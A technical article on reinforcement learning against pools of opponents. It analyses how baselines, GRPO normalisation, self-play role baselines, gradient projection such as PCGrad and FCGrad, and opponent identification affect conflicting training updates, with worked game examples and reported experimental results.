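Beating an opponent that the learner nearly always loses to is much stronger evidence of good play than beating one it nearly always beats. The policy gradient accounts for this through the baseline, the result expected before an action. If the baseline averages over the wrong games, updates become noisier, and training signals from different opponents can seem to conflict when they don't. Other errors in computing advantages can remove a training signal.

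### One batch, two opponents

Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of games against opponents A and B. The learner wins 90% of its games against A and 10% against B. A win is worth +1 and a loss −1, so the average result is 0.8 against A, −0.8 against B and 0 overall.

| Result | Share of batch | Advantage, shared baseline | Advantage, per-opponent baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win against A | 45% | +1 | +0.2 |
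| Loss to A | 5% | −1 | −1.8 |
| Win against B | 5% | +1 | +1.8 |
| Loss to B | 45% | −1 | −0.2 |

The two sets of advantages look very different, but they give the same gradient on average. For any number b that doesn't depend on the action,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A shared baseline therefore can't create a real conflict between A and B, but it does add noise that can look like one.

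Suppose the learner chooses between two openings, X and Y, with equal probability, and the choice has no effect on who wins. In ten games against each opponent, it happens to play X six times and Y four times. With the shared baseline, games against A have an average advantage of +0.8 whatever the opening, so the two extra games with X make X more likely. Games against B have an average advantage of −0.8, so they make X less likely. The average gradients for X's logit are +0.08 and −0.08, so the training signals appear to conflict over a choice that doesn't matter. With per-opponent baselines, both gradients average zero.

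In another batch, the learner might play X more often against A and less often against B, and the two gradients would falsely agree. These errors cancel over many batches, but they make the cosine from any one batch less reliable. For moves that barely affect the result, the variance of the gradient estimate is proportional to the average squared advantage, which is 1 with the shared baseline and 0.36 with separate ones. The shared baseline would therefore require about 2.8 times as many games for the same precision.

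### Group-relative policy optimisation

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, gets its baseline from a group of attempts at the same task. If R_j is the result of attempt j, and μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, then

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

*ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) applied GRPO to Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game in which a player who draws the exploding card without a Defuse card loses. Each group was 16 games against one opponent. If the learner wins 10 of them, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.968. Each win then has an advantage of about +0.775 and each loss about −1.29. Because the mean comes from games against one opponent, a win over a weak opponent gets a small positive advantage and a loss to it gets a large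 negative one.

GRPO gives every move in a game the same advantage, so it doesn't distinguish the move that decided the result from the others. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the expected result from each position, so it can discourage a bad move even in a game that the learner won. In Ananda Kumar's experiments, the two methods ended with similar win rates against a player that moved at random, 84.1% for PPO and 82.4% for GRPO.

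If all 16 games have the same result, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. This happens in about 19% of groups when the learner wins 90% of its games, and in 85% when it wins 99%. With groups of 64 games, the size Ananda Kumar used in later training, the figures fall to about 0.1% and 53%.

### Dividing by the standard deviation re-weights the pool

Subtracting each opponent's mean leaves the training objective alone, but dividing by each opponent's standard deviation changes it. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, show that GRPO divides the expected gradient for each question by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question. With opponents in place of questions, the learner follows

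$$\sum_o \frac{q(o)}{\sigma_o}\, \nabla_\theta\, u(\pi_\theta, o),$$

where q(o) is still opponent o's share of the games. The standard deviation is 1 for an even match-up and 0.6 for one that the learner wins 90% or 10% of the time. A gradient of a given size therefore counts 1.7 times as much if it comes from the lopsided match-up. At a win rate of 99%, it counts five times as much.

Dividing each opponent's returns by their standard deviation can reverse an update. Suppose a policy change would raise the learner's win rate by 1 percentage point against an opponent it beats half the time and lower it by 0.7 points against one it beats 90% of the time. If the learner plays both equally often, the change improves its average win rate. With returns of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the standard deviations are 1 and 0.6. After division, the gain still counts as 1 but the loss counts as 0.7/0.6,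 or about 1.17, so the update moves the policy in the opposite direction.

When games can only be won or lost, dividing by the standard deviation of the returns makes the learner maximise the average of arcsin √p instead of its average win rate p. This function is steepest when p is near 0% or 100%. The division also partly undoes prioritised sampling. AlphaStar's p(1 − p) rule chooses an even opponent 2.8 times as often as one that the learner beats 90% of the time, but after the division the even opponent has only 1.7 times as much weight. Ananda Kumar's league uses both prioritised sampling and this division.

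Ge and colleagues argue that dividing by the standard deviation of each question's rewards helps because it adapts the step size to the question. When rewards vary a lot, the objective can curve more sharply, so a smaller step is safer. In their experiments on mathematics problems, this division beat the alternatives for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the methods were statistically indistinguishable at 7 billion. Their main proof assumes that gradients from different questions are perpendicular. Opponents whose updates conflict violate that assumption, so the proof is no reason to expect the same benefit in a pool that contains them.

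Using one mean and one standard deviation for everything causes a different problem. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, studied teams of language-model agents with different jobs, such as searching and answering. They found that shared statistics multiply the average squared length of agent k's gradient by roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where μ_k and σ_k are the agent's own mean and standard deviation. The same algebra applies to opponents. Suppose an exploiter supplies 10% of the games and the learner beats it only 10% of the time, while winning 90% of its other games. The factor is 4.1 for the exploiter and 0.65 for everyone else. Most of the 4.1 comes from the gap between the exploiter's mean and the pool's, so the exploiter's games mainly contribute noise.

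Feng and colleagues normalised each agent's advantages with that agent's own mean and standard deviation. This largely eliminated sudden spikes in the gradient and raised average accuracy over ordinary GRPO by 5.6% on mathematics and 15.2% on search tasks. For an opponent pool, it is safer to subtract each opponent's own mean but divide every advantage by the same number. In the exploiter example, the factor is then 0.61 for all opponents, and the sampling rule still determines how much each one counts.

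### One network playing both sides

In self-play, one network often plays both roles, and the roles may not be equally strong. The first player won 63.4% of the games between Ananda Kumar's trained agents, so the expected result was about +0.27 for the first player and −0.27 for the second. In a zero-sum game, each self-play game adds a result and its negative to the batch. The average over both roles is therefore exactly zero, however unfair the game is, and subtracting it as a baseline has no effect.

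*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, with a separate baseline for each role in each game. After a game with result R, the baseline moves 5% of the way towards R, and the advantage is R minus the new baseline. Updating the baseline before subtracting it makes every advantage 5% smaller but doesn't change the direction of the update.

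Liu and colleagues compared training with role baselines to training with no baseline. Without role baselines, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing. Their accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150, and the gradient became erratic before shrinking almost to zero. With role baselines, responses stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and the average score on general reasoning tests rose from 40% to 47%.

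Such a severe collapse is hard to explain by noise from role differences alone. If the first player wins 63.4% of games, role baselines reduce the variance by only about 7%. The roles may have been much less equal in these games. Or the noise may have become a systematic error, because SPIRAL makes two passes over each batch and clips large changes to the policy. Clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently, so the proof that a constant baseline doesn't bias the gradient covers only the first step. *Breaking the Impasse* goes further and attributes biased gradients to shared baselines, which is incorrect for that first step if the baseline is constant.

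*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu et al., 2025) also subtracts a separate mean for each role, without dividing by the standard deviation. To test the effect, the paper trains two models per game, one with role-specific means and one without. The table shows each model's score on its training game and on a harder related game. Where there are two scores, the first is for moving first and the second is for moving second.

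| Training game | Test game | Separate role means | Shared mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tic-tac-toe | Tic-tac-toe | 75.3 / 32.1 | 82.7 / 31.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Connect Four | 30.7 / 14.9 | 25.4 / 10.5 |
| Kuhn poker | Kuhn poker | 79.0 / 22.5 | 75.4 / 19.6 |
| Kuhn poker | Leduc hold'em | 63.9 / 62.1 | 35.7 / 21.5 |
| Mini Hanabi | Mini Hanabi | 55.6 | 52.5 |
| Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi | 33.9 | 32.1 |

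The differences on the training games are small, and the tic-tac-toe model did better as first player with a shared mean. The clearest benefit of separate means is in Leduc hold'em, where the model trained on Kuhn poker lost much of its skill without them. But the tic-tac-toe model's score as second player in Leduc rose from 27.7 with separate means to 49.9 with a shared one. The table has no error bars, so it is hard to know how much of this is chance. The small effect in Hanabi fits the theory, because Hanabi partners share their rewards and a shared mean is about right for both.

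Even an accurate baseline provides no signal if every game ends the same way. *Breaking the Impasse* describes this in a trading game. The models learned the rules and their training rewards rose, but results became almost completely predictable, and their win rate against a fixed Gemini 2.0 opponent fell. The proposed remedy, DEPT, detects when results are predictable and then compares common outcomes with the highest value the running baseline has reached, and rare outcomes with the lowest. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way won 32% of its trading games against three commercial models, compared with 17% to 21% for GRPO and the role-baseline methods.

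A baseline that depends on the outcome effectively changes the reward. DEPT gives the learner extra reward for unusual results, including bad ones. If nearly every game is a draw and the running baseline has varied by more than 1 point, DEPT at full strength gives a loss a higher advantage than a draw. This may be worthwhile to restart exploration, but the learner is no longer trained only to win.

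### When one output is scored as both players

A self-play system can also erase its training signal by giving one output two opposite rewards. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines models that read a payoff table and write a strategy for each player. Suppose the model writes G answers, and the training code scores each answer k twice, giving it reward r_k as the row player and −r_k as the column player. All 2G rewards go into one GRPO group.

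For every reward in the group there is an equal and opposite one, so the mean is exactly zero. The standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} r_k^2}.$$

The two advantages of answer k are r_k/s and −r_k/s. Both multiply the gradient of the same text, y_k, so its contribution to the update is

$$\frac{r_k}{s}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k) - \frac{r_k}{s}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k) = 0.$$

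The sum over all the answers is also zero. If every reward is zero, s is zero too, but then the rewards contain no signal anyway. This cancellation is exact in every batch, so collecting more data doesn't help. The model can still change if the training objective has a term that pulls it towards a reference model, but that term contains no information about the game.

Nie and colleagues note that the result doesn't cover systems with separate copies of the policy or asymmetric normalisation groups. Putting the row and column rewards in separate groups doesn't by itself stop the advantages from cancelling. If the row rewards have mean m and standard deviation d, the two advantages are (r_k − m)/d and −(r_k − m)/d, which add up to zero. Without normalisation, the rewards r_k and −r_k cancel too.

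Ordinary self-play avoids this because the two players write different text. If the first player wins, training makes its moves more likely and the second player's less likely, and these gradients differ even when one network plays both sides. SPIRAL and MARSHAL work this way. Nie and colleagues instead reward each pair of strategies for low exploitability. After training on games with two or three actions per player, their models solved an average of 37% of games with five actions, up from 2%, although the three training runs ranged from 14% to 58%. A game counted as solved if the best of four attempts came close enough to equilibrium.

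### Why SEPO's penalty may have no effect

Similar algebra raises a problem for SEPO's penalties for exploitation, collusion and harm to others. Arumugam and colleagues train their models with a version of GRPO that computes advantages separately for each round of a game. Let u_{t,r} be the payoff in round t of rollout r, where a rollout is one complete game, and let P be the total penalty. If all the rollouts against one training opponent share the same P, the advantage is

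$$A_{t,r} = \frac{(u_{t,r} - P) - (\bar{u}_t - P)}{\sigma_t} = \frac{u_{t,r} - \bar{u}_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where the bar marks the average over rollouts in round t. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to σ_t to avoid division by zero.) The penalty disappears. For example, if two rollouts earn 3 and 5 points in a round, their advantages are −1 and +1. With a penalty of 10, the rewards become −7 and −5, but the advantages are still −1 and +1.

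Arumugam and colleagues recognise that a shared penalty P cancels when they average over whole games. It also cancels in their per-round method, because that method subtracts an average taken within a single round and P is the same for every rollout in that average. They write that the penalty survives there because payoffs differ between rounds, but those differences don't affect an average taken within one round.

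The paper also describes the penalty in two incompatible ways. In one passage, SEPO measures exploitation separately for each rollout, against a freshly sampled opponent, so the penalty varies within the group. Algorithm 1 instead computes P once per training opponent, before the rollouts begin, and subtracts that same value from all of them. The text accompanying the reward formula matches the algorithm.

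Measuring a separate penalty P_r for each rollout would stop the exact cancellation but would still not teach the model to avoid exploitation. The penalty comes from separate games against adversaries, while the update changes the probabilities of moves in the game against the training opponent. Those moves have no influence on P_r, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P_r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,r} \mid s_{t,r})\big] = \mathbb{E}[P_r]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,r} \mid s_{t,r})\big] = 0.$$

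A rollout would get a low reward because the same model happened to do badly in an unrelated game. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fix this. The random penalties make the rewards more variable, which weakens the payoff signal and adds no information about how to resist an adversary.

For the penalty to work, the moves from the adversary games must enter the loss. The code could treat each adversary's games as a separate group and make moves less likely when those moves let the adversary earn more reward than usual. The penalty weight λ_e should then multiply the advantages after normalisation. If it multiplied the rewards beforehand, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it.

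The number of rollouts is another weakness. The main text gives two per training opponent, while a table of settings in the appendix gives four. With only two, the advantages are +1 and −1 whenever the payoffs differ, so a difference of 0.01 points has as much influence as a difference of 5.

If the code follows Algorithm 1, SEPO is ordinary payoff training plus a pull towards the reference model, and an overlap between the payoff and exploitation pools has no effect on the gradient. Some of its safety gains could still be real side effects of seeking a higher payoff. For example, in the bargaining game, a model that always demands 4 out of 10 earns as much from the bots that demand 5 and 6 as a model that always demands 2 earns from the entire payoff pool, so any deal with the pool's conceding bot puts it ahead. Its talks with the adversaries that demand 7 and 8 break down, which gives it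 an exploitation score of zero without any penalty.

The ablation by Arumugam and colleagues is inconclusive. In the prisoner's dilemma, they report an exploitation score of 0.33 ± 0.02 when they normalised over whole games and 0.312 ± 0.011 when they normalised by round. The difference of 0.018 is smaller than the uncertainty on the first figure. They also describe 0.33 as matching the original model, but elsewhere in the paper both original models score at least 0.625 in this game.

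A larger difference wouldn't have shown that the penalty works either, because a shared penalty cancels in both versions. The versions differ in how they assign credit for payoffs. According to the published formula, the per-round version credits a move only with that round's payoff. Defection always earns more within a round, so the per-round version favours defection even against tit-for-tat. Defecting more often would also reduce the lead of an adversary that always defects. MARSHAL instead credits each turn with the sum of rewards from that turn to the end of the game, then subtracts the mean.

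### Luck and conflict

Luck can also make games against a single opponent push the policy in opposite directions. In Exploding Kittens, a player can make the right move and lose on the next draw. Ananda Kumar found that this caused problems for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of examples, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Each pair consisted of a game the agent had won and one it had lost, so the same move in the same situation could be preferred in one pair and rejected in another.

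The training loss rose from below 1 to an average of 3,503 in the last tenth of the run, which means the policy had come to favour the moves from lost games. The DPO agent won 63.0% of its games against a random player, the lowest of the five methods tested. Ananda Kumar blames the contradictory pairs, but they are probably only part of the cause, because when two pairs directly contradict each other, the DPO loss is lowest if the policy has no preference between the two moves. Large update steps, or replacing the reference policy every 500 updates, may have caused noisy preferences to keep growing.

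Such pairs can be noisy. Suppose a good move wins 55% of the time, the alternative wins 50%, and the agent chooses each equally often. Among pairs in which the won and lost games contain different moves, the worse move is in the won game 45% of the time. PPO and GRPO are subject to the same noise, but they average over many results, so the good move gradually becomes more likely. The difference in the moves' average results still takes about 800 games with each move to reach twice its standard error.

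Playing more games against the same opponent reduces the effect of luck on the gradient estimate, but it doesn't remove a real conflict between opponents. If a learner plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, its gradients against an opponent that always plays rock and one that always plays paper would still have a cosine of about −1/2, even when estimated from millions of games.

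## Ways to reduce conflicting updates

The right remedy depends on why the updates conflict. If the cause is a strategic trade-off, the agent needs more information about the opponent or an objective that specifies which compromise to make. For parameter interference, using separate weights or combining the gradients differently may be enough.

### Letting the policy identify its opponent

Suppose a learner plays one round of rock-paper-scissors, scoring 1 point for a win and 0 for a tie, against an opponent that is equally likely to be one that always plays rock or one that always plays paper. Giving the learner a label that identifies the opponent raises its best average score from 0.5 to 1. The label is easy to provide during training because the training code chooses the opponent. Labels aren't available for real opponents after training, so the policy has to infer which opponent it is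 facing from how that opponent plays.

Neural population learning, the method in *NeuPL*, uses both labels and inference. It trains a whole PSRO-style population inside one network. Each member i has a vector σ_i, which lists how often it trains against each of the other members, and the network receives this vector as an extra input:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid h, \sigma_i),$$

where h is everything the player has observed so far in the game. The vector specifies the mixture of opponents to respond to, but not which of them is playing the current game. To infer that, the network has a memory that carries information from one step to the next.

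The researchers tested the method in running-with-scissors, a grid-world version of rock-paper-scissors. Two players collect items that stand for rock, paper and scissors, and each sees only a small area around itself. They compare inventories when one tags the other or after 500 steps. The first three members of the population each specialised in one item. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, no strategy can beat an even mixture of those three. The fourth member beat the mixture by watching its opponent before choosing a counter, and the fifth learned a deceptive strategy in response. The trade-off had largely disappeared because players could gather information before committing to a strategy.

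A NeuPL population of eight also beat populations of eight from ordinary PSRO, even when PSRO had twice as many training updates. Part of this advantage probably came from shared skills rather than less conflict. When the researchers trained new agents against fixed mixtures of four or seven members, only those that inherited the population's perception and memory layers found a winning strategy. One drawback is that the method used 30% of its games to estimate payoffs between members. The experiments also covered only symmetric zero-sum games.

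### Weighting a response to each opponent

Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, train a separate response to each opponent and combine them during play. Their method, Q-Mixing, uses Q-values. Q(s, a | o) is the payoff the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s against opponent o and plays its best response from then on. If b(o) is the learner's belief that it is facing o, the combined value is

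$$Q(s, a) = \sum_{o} b(o)\, Q(s, a \mid o),$$

and the learner picks the action with the highest value. Take the opponent that always plays either rock or paper, and let p be the believed probability of rock. Playing rock is then worth −(1 − p), paper is worth p and scissors is worth 1 − 2p. Paper is the best choice when p is above 1/3, and scissors is best below that. A change of belief changes the response without any further training.

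This formula is exact in a game with a single decision. In longer games it is an approximation, because each Q-value is calculated as if the learner will play the right response to that opponent for the rest of the game. Q-Mixing therefore undervalues moves that reveal who the opponent is. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to play rock or paper, and the learner can give up 0.2 points to find out which. Specialists trained against either opponent have no use for this information, so both value checking at 0.8 and not checking at 1. Averaging their values leads the learner to skip the check and play paper, which earns 0.5 on average, when checking would have earned 0.8. Smith and colleagues describe a version that accounts for later observations, but it needs a full model of the game and of every opponent.

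In a grid-world soccer game with five fixed opponents, Q-Mixing did slightly better than a single policy trained against an even mixture of the five, though its results were slightly more variable. Each method used 300,000 steps of experience in total, and the comparison covered 860 different mixtures of those opponents.

Q-Mixing also beat the policy trained against the mixture in an apple-gathering game where apples regrow faster when more of them are left nearby. It did so even with a fixed belief that gave all three opponents equal weight. Against one of those opponents, a specialist averaged 228 points and the mixture-trained policy averaged 208, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

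Q-Mixing needs a network for every opponent, so it uses more memory and computation as the pool grows. To avoid this, Smith and colleagues used distillation to train one network, the size of a single specialist, to imitate the combined Q-values. It performed about as well as the original combination, so one small network can represent the better policy. With a fixed belief, the combined policy also has no more information about its opponent than the mixture-trained policy has. The mixture-trained policy's lower score is therefore more likely to come from interference or less training than from a strategic trade-off.

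### When opponents look alike

Smith and colleagues also trained a classifier to update the learner's belief during play. Its loss, −log b(o), falls as it assigns a higher probability to the true opponent o. In the apple game, the classifier improved results across mixtures but made them much more variable. When it misidentified the opponent, the learner could keep choosing bad moves throughout the game.

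No classifier can distinguish two opponents before they behave differently. If they are equally likely and have behaved identically so far, the best possible output is 50% for each, which gives a loss of log 2 (about 0.69) however large the network is. Adding an identification loss can help a policy with memory retain clues about its opponent, but only those the opponent has already given.

The damage depends on how much the learner must commit to before it can identify its opponent. Suppose rock-paper-scissors lasts ten rounds and the opponent repeats either rock or paper throughout. The first round reveals which move, so the learner can average 9.5 points out of 10. If it must commit to one move for all ten rounds, it can average only 5. A StarCraft II player who must choose which buildings to construct before scouting the opponent faces a similar problem.

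An overconfident classifier can also lower the learner's score. In one round against the rock-or-paper opponent, a classifier that wrongly assigns a 90% probability to paper makes the learner play scissors, which averages 0 points instead of the 0.5 available from playing paper. The training data may encourage such mistakes. Smith and colleagues trained their classifier on games played by the specialists, so it could learn to recognise each specialist's habits instead of its opponent's. Those habits become misleading clues once a combined policy is playing. The classifier also saw only the current observation, so it couldn't use an opponent's earlier moves unless their effects were still visible.

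Training the classifier on games played by the combined policy and giving it a memory would address both weaknesses. But in some general-sum settings, better identification can remove cooperation.

### Separating the parameters

If each response has its own network, training against rock can't change the weights used against paper. This prevents parameter interference between the responses, but the strategic trade-off remains, because an agent with perfect responses to both rock and paper still has to decide which one to use. Each network also has to learn the basics of the game separately, which NeuPL is designed to avoid.

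Tessera and colleagues propose a compromise for teams of agents. HyperMARL uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. If e_i is a vector of numbers that represents agent i, the hypernetwork h produces that agent's policy weights:

$$\theta_i = h_\psi(e_i).$$

Training changes the shared parameters ψ, and in one version it changes the vectors e_i too. The gradient for ψ is

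$$\nabla_\psi J = \sum_i \nabla_\psi h_\psi(e_i)\; \mathbb{E}\big[A\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a \mid s)\big].$$

In HyperMARL's gradient, each agent's term is an expectation multiplied by a factor. The expectation depends on what agent i saw and did, while the factor depends only on the agent's label and the hypernetwork. HyperMARL therefore averages each agent's experience before applying the part that depends on the label. In an ordinary shared network, the observations and the label pass through the same weights, so every update mixes them. The agents' terms in HyperMARL can still conflict when they are summed, because all agents share the hypernetwork's parameters ψ.

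In the game that rewards agents for choosing different actions, HyperMARL had less gradient conflict than a shared network with labels and earned more reward. It also matched separate networks in Dispersion, a task where four agents must collect different pieces of food. The ordinary shared network did worse there, even when enlarged to have as many trainable parameters as HyperMARL, so a lack of capacity was not the problem.

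To test the explanation more directly, Tessera and colleagues fed the observations into the hypernetwork along with the agent's label, which mixed the two again. Performance fell both in Dispersion and in a simulated humanoid that 17 agents control together.

HyperMARL uses more parameters than separate networks when there are a few agents but fewer when there are many, because its size grows very little as agents are added. It can also be sensitive to the length of the vectors. In a battle game with 20 agents, one configuration won 33% of games with vectors of four numbers but 12% with vectors of 64. An ordinary shared network with the same learning rate won 31%.

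These experiments involved teammates, not opponents. To apply the method to an opponent pool, a developer could replace the agent's vector with one that represents an opponent or a mixture of opponents. The learner would then need a way to infer that vector in games against people or unfamiliar agents. NeuPL splits its network in a similar way. Its members share perception and memory, and the vector σ_i enters only at the final part of the network, which chooses actions.

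### Projecting the gradients

Another approach keeps the shared network but changes the update. Projecting conflicting gradients (PCGrad), the method in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, removes the part of each gradient that opposes another. If g_A · g_B is negative, PCGrad replaces g_A with

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\, g_B.$$

PCGrad changes the gradients for opponents A and B, g_A and g_B, only when they conflict, meaning their dot product is negative. It subtracts from g_A the component that lies along g_B. The result is perpendicular to g_B, so a small step along it barely changes the payoff against B. PCGrad does the same to g_B, using the original g_A, and adds the two results.

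For a learner that plays each move of rock-paper-scissors with equal probability, the gradients against an opponent that always plays rock and one that always plays paper have an inner product of −1/9, and each has squared length 2/9. PCGrad therefore adds half of each gradient to the other.

| Gradient | Rock logit | Paper logit | Scissors logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Against rock | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
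| Against paper | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Sum | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Against rock, projected | −1/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| Against paper, projected | −1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Sum after projection | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

PCGrad makes the step 50% longer but doesn't change its direction, so the learner still moves from rock towards paper, and its payoff against scissors falls 50% faster. Whenever two gradients have equal length and a negative cosine similarity c, PCGrad multiplies their sum by 1 − c. Many optimisers rescale gradients automatically and would undo most of this increase.

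PCGrad has more effect when the gradients differ in length. Suppose g_A has length 10, g_B has length 1 and their cosine is −1/2. A small step along the plain sum would make the learner worse against B, because the longer gradient dominates. After projection, the update is 1.05g_A + 6g_B, which helps against both opponents. In an opponent pool, short gradients often come from lopsided match-ups, so PCGrad can give those opponents much more influence than the sampling rule was meant to give them.

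With more opponents, the order of the projections matters. When the learner plays all three moves equally, the gradients against rock, paper and scissors cancel, as they should at equilibrium. PCGrad projects each gradient against the other two in random order. Six of the eight equally likely combinations of orders produce a nonzero update. These updates average to zero, but each one moves the learner away from equilibrium.

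Projection can also erase a useful signal. In matching pennies, a policy is a single number, the probability of heads, so two conflicting gradients point in exactly opposite directions. If 70% of opponents always show heads and 30% always show tails, the matching player should learn to show heads, but PCGrad projects both gradients to zero and the player stops learning. In a large network with noisy gradients, two gradients are unlikely to be exactly opposite.

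*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad is hard to analyse in general because it has no clear objective at each step. The paper cites a convergence guarantee for two tasks with convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) losses, but this guarantees only that training reaches a point where no small change helps both tasks. The guarantee usually doesn't apply to games against several opponents.

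PCGrad is most likely to help when conflicting gradients also differ greatly in length and the loss has high curvature. A large step can then overshoot on the dominant task and harm the other task more than that task's gradient predicts. *Gradient Surgery* reports an improvement of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning. However, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma et al., 2022) found that neither PCGrad nor several similar methods consistently beat a plain sum of the losses. The differences were either statistically insignificant or small enough that standard regularisation and stabilisation could close them.

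The plain sum also uses much less memory and needs only one backward pass through the network, whereas PCGrad needs a separate gradient for each opponent. For a model with 4 billion parameters, each gradient takes about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing ten takes about 80 gigabytes. Grouping similar opponents would reduce the number of gradients but hide any conflicts within a group.

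### Projection with two goals or two roles

*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) uses projection to handle conflicts between an agent's own return and the average return of its group. The method, FCGrad, computes a gradient for each return. If the gradients agree, it takes a weighted sum. If they conflict, it uses only the gradient of the lower return, after removing the part that would reduce the other return. An agent that earns less than the group average therefore tries to earn more without lowering that average.

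The method was tested in three games. In Coins, two players earn a point for any coin they take, but a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. In this version, 15 out of 16 coins are green. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody clears away waste. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the players pick too many. The table shows the Gini coefficient of the players' returns, which measures inequality and is zero when everyone earns the same.

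| Update | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own return only | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Group return only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Weighted sum | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| PCGrad | 0.039 | 0.469 | 0.101 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

FCGrad also gave the worst-off player the highest return in all three games. But most of the improvement in Coins and Cleanup came from using both returns, since the weighted sum made players' returns nearly as equal as FCGrad did. In Cleanup, PCGrad made returns much less equal than the weighted sum did, so removing conflict does not guarantee fairness. Each result is an average of only four training runs, and Kim and Sycara used a different weight for each game.

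Kim and Sycara prove that a small enough FCGrad update does not reduce the updating agent's own return or the group's average return. But all the agents learn at once, and one agent's update may still reduce another agent's return. Kim and Sycara also prove that the gap between individual and group returns shrinks to zero if conflicts keep recurring, though they acknowledge that this condition may fail in practice.

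The objectives in these games do conflict, and projecting the gradients doesn't change that. FCGrad resolves the conflict by favouring whichever return is lower. The same approach could combine a payoff term with an exploitation penalty, but a designer would first have to put the two on a comparable scale.

*ACE-SQL* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) found conflict between two cooperative roles in one 8-billion-parameter language model that answers questions about databases. The retriever selects the relevant columns, and the generator writes a query using them. Each role has its own prompt, so parameter interference is a more likely cause of the conflict than missing information about which role the model has.

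Chen and colleagues tracked how often the two roles' gradients had a negative cosine, and they describe the rate as high throughout training. Noise alone can produce many negative cosines, so a comparison between gradients from the same role would make this stronger evidence of conflict between the roles. The effect on accuracy is easier to interpret. After supervised training, the model answered 63.6% of the test questions correctly. Reinforcement learning raised this to 65.3% with PCGrad but lowered it to 63.2% without it.

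The 2.1-point difference amounts to about 32 of the 1,534 test questions, so it is suggestive but not large. Chen and colleagues also helped training by raising the generator's weight gradually from 0 to 1 over the first quarter of it. Without this schedule, accuracy was 64.5%. Like Kim and Sycara, they did not use an opponent pool, so neither study shows how well projection would work when updates from different opponents conflict.

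### Changing the objective

Giving each objective its own pool, with no shared opponents, prevents one opponent from being scored for two purposes, but it leaves fewer opponents to estimate each term. In SEPO's single-issue bargaining game, removing the shared demand-8 bot from the exploitation pool would leave only the demand-7 bot, which would still cause a conflict. If a conflict comes from the game itself, the designer has to decide which compromise the learner should aim for.

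Explicit weights on opponents take little compute and show which opponents training prioritizes. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose an opponent that always plays rock has weight w and one that always plays paper has weight 1 − w. As with the beliefs in Q-Mixing, the best move switches from scissors to paper as w rises past 1/3. At w = 1/3, the two moves and any mixture of them tie. No choice of weights makes a mixed policy strictly better than the best single move, because the weighted average payoff is linear in the move probabilities.

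A worst-case objective can favour balance. It maximises the learner's lowest payoff against any member of the pool O:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{o \in O}\; u(\pi, o).$$

For the pool of rock and paper, the solution is to play paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third.

| Policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors (outside the pool) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
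| Always scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two thirds paper, one third scissors | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 |

The balanced policy averages 1/3 of a point against an even mixture of rock and paper, compared with 1/2 for always playing paper, but its worst result within the pool is better. It still does badly against scissors because the objective covers only the opponents the designer included.

One way to train such a policy is to keep increasing the weight of opponents that the learner does badly against. This works like adding a second player who tries to minimise the learner's payoff. Training can therefore cycle, as self-play does in matching pennies, and the same remedies apply.

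AlphaStar's rule for sampling hard opponents approximates this objective. In the smaller AlphaStar experiments, however, prioritised sampling of past opponents made the agent stronger but did little to improve its worst result against its own past versions.

A worst-case objective can also give too much influence to an opponent that no learner can do well against. For example, suppose a learner plays one round of bargaining over 10 points against either a bot that demands 5 or a bot that demands 8. The learner can get at most 2 from the second bot, so maximising its worst payoff means always demanding 2, even though it could get 5 from the first bot.

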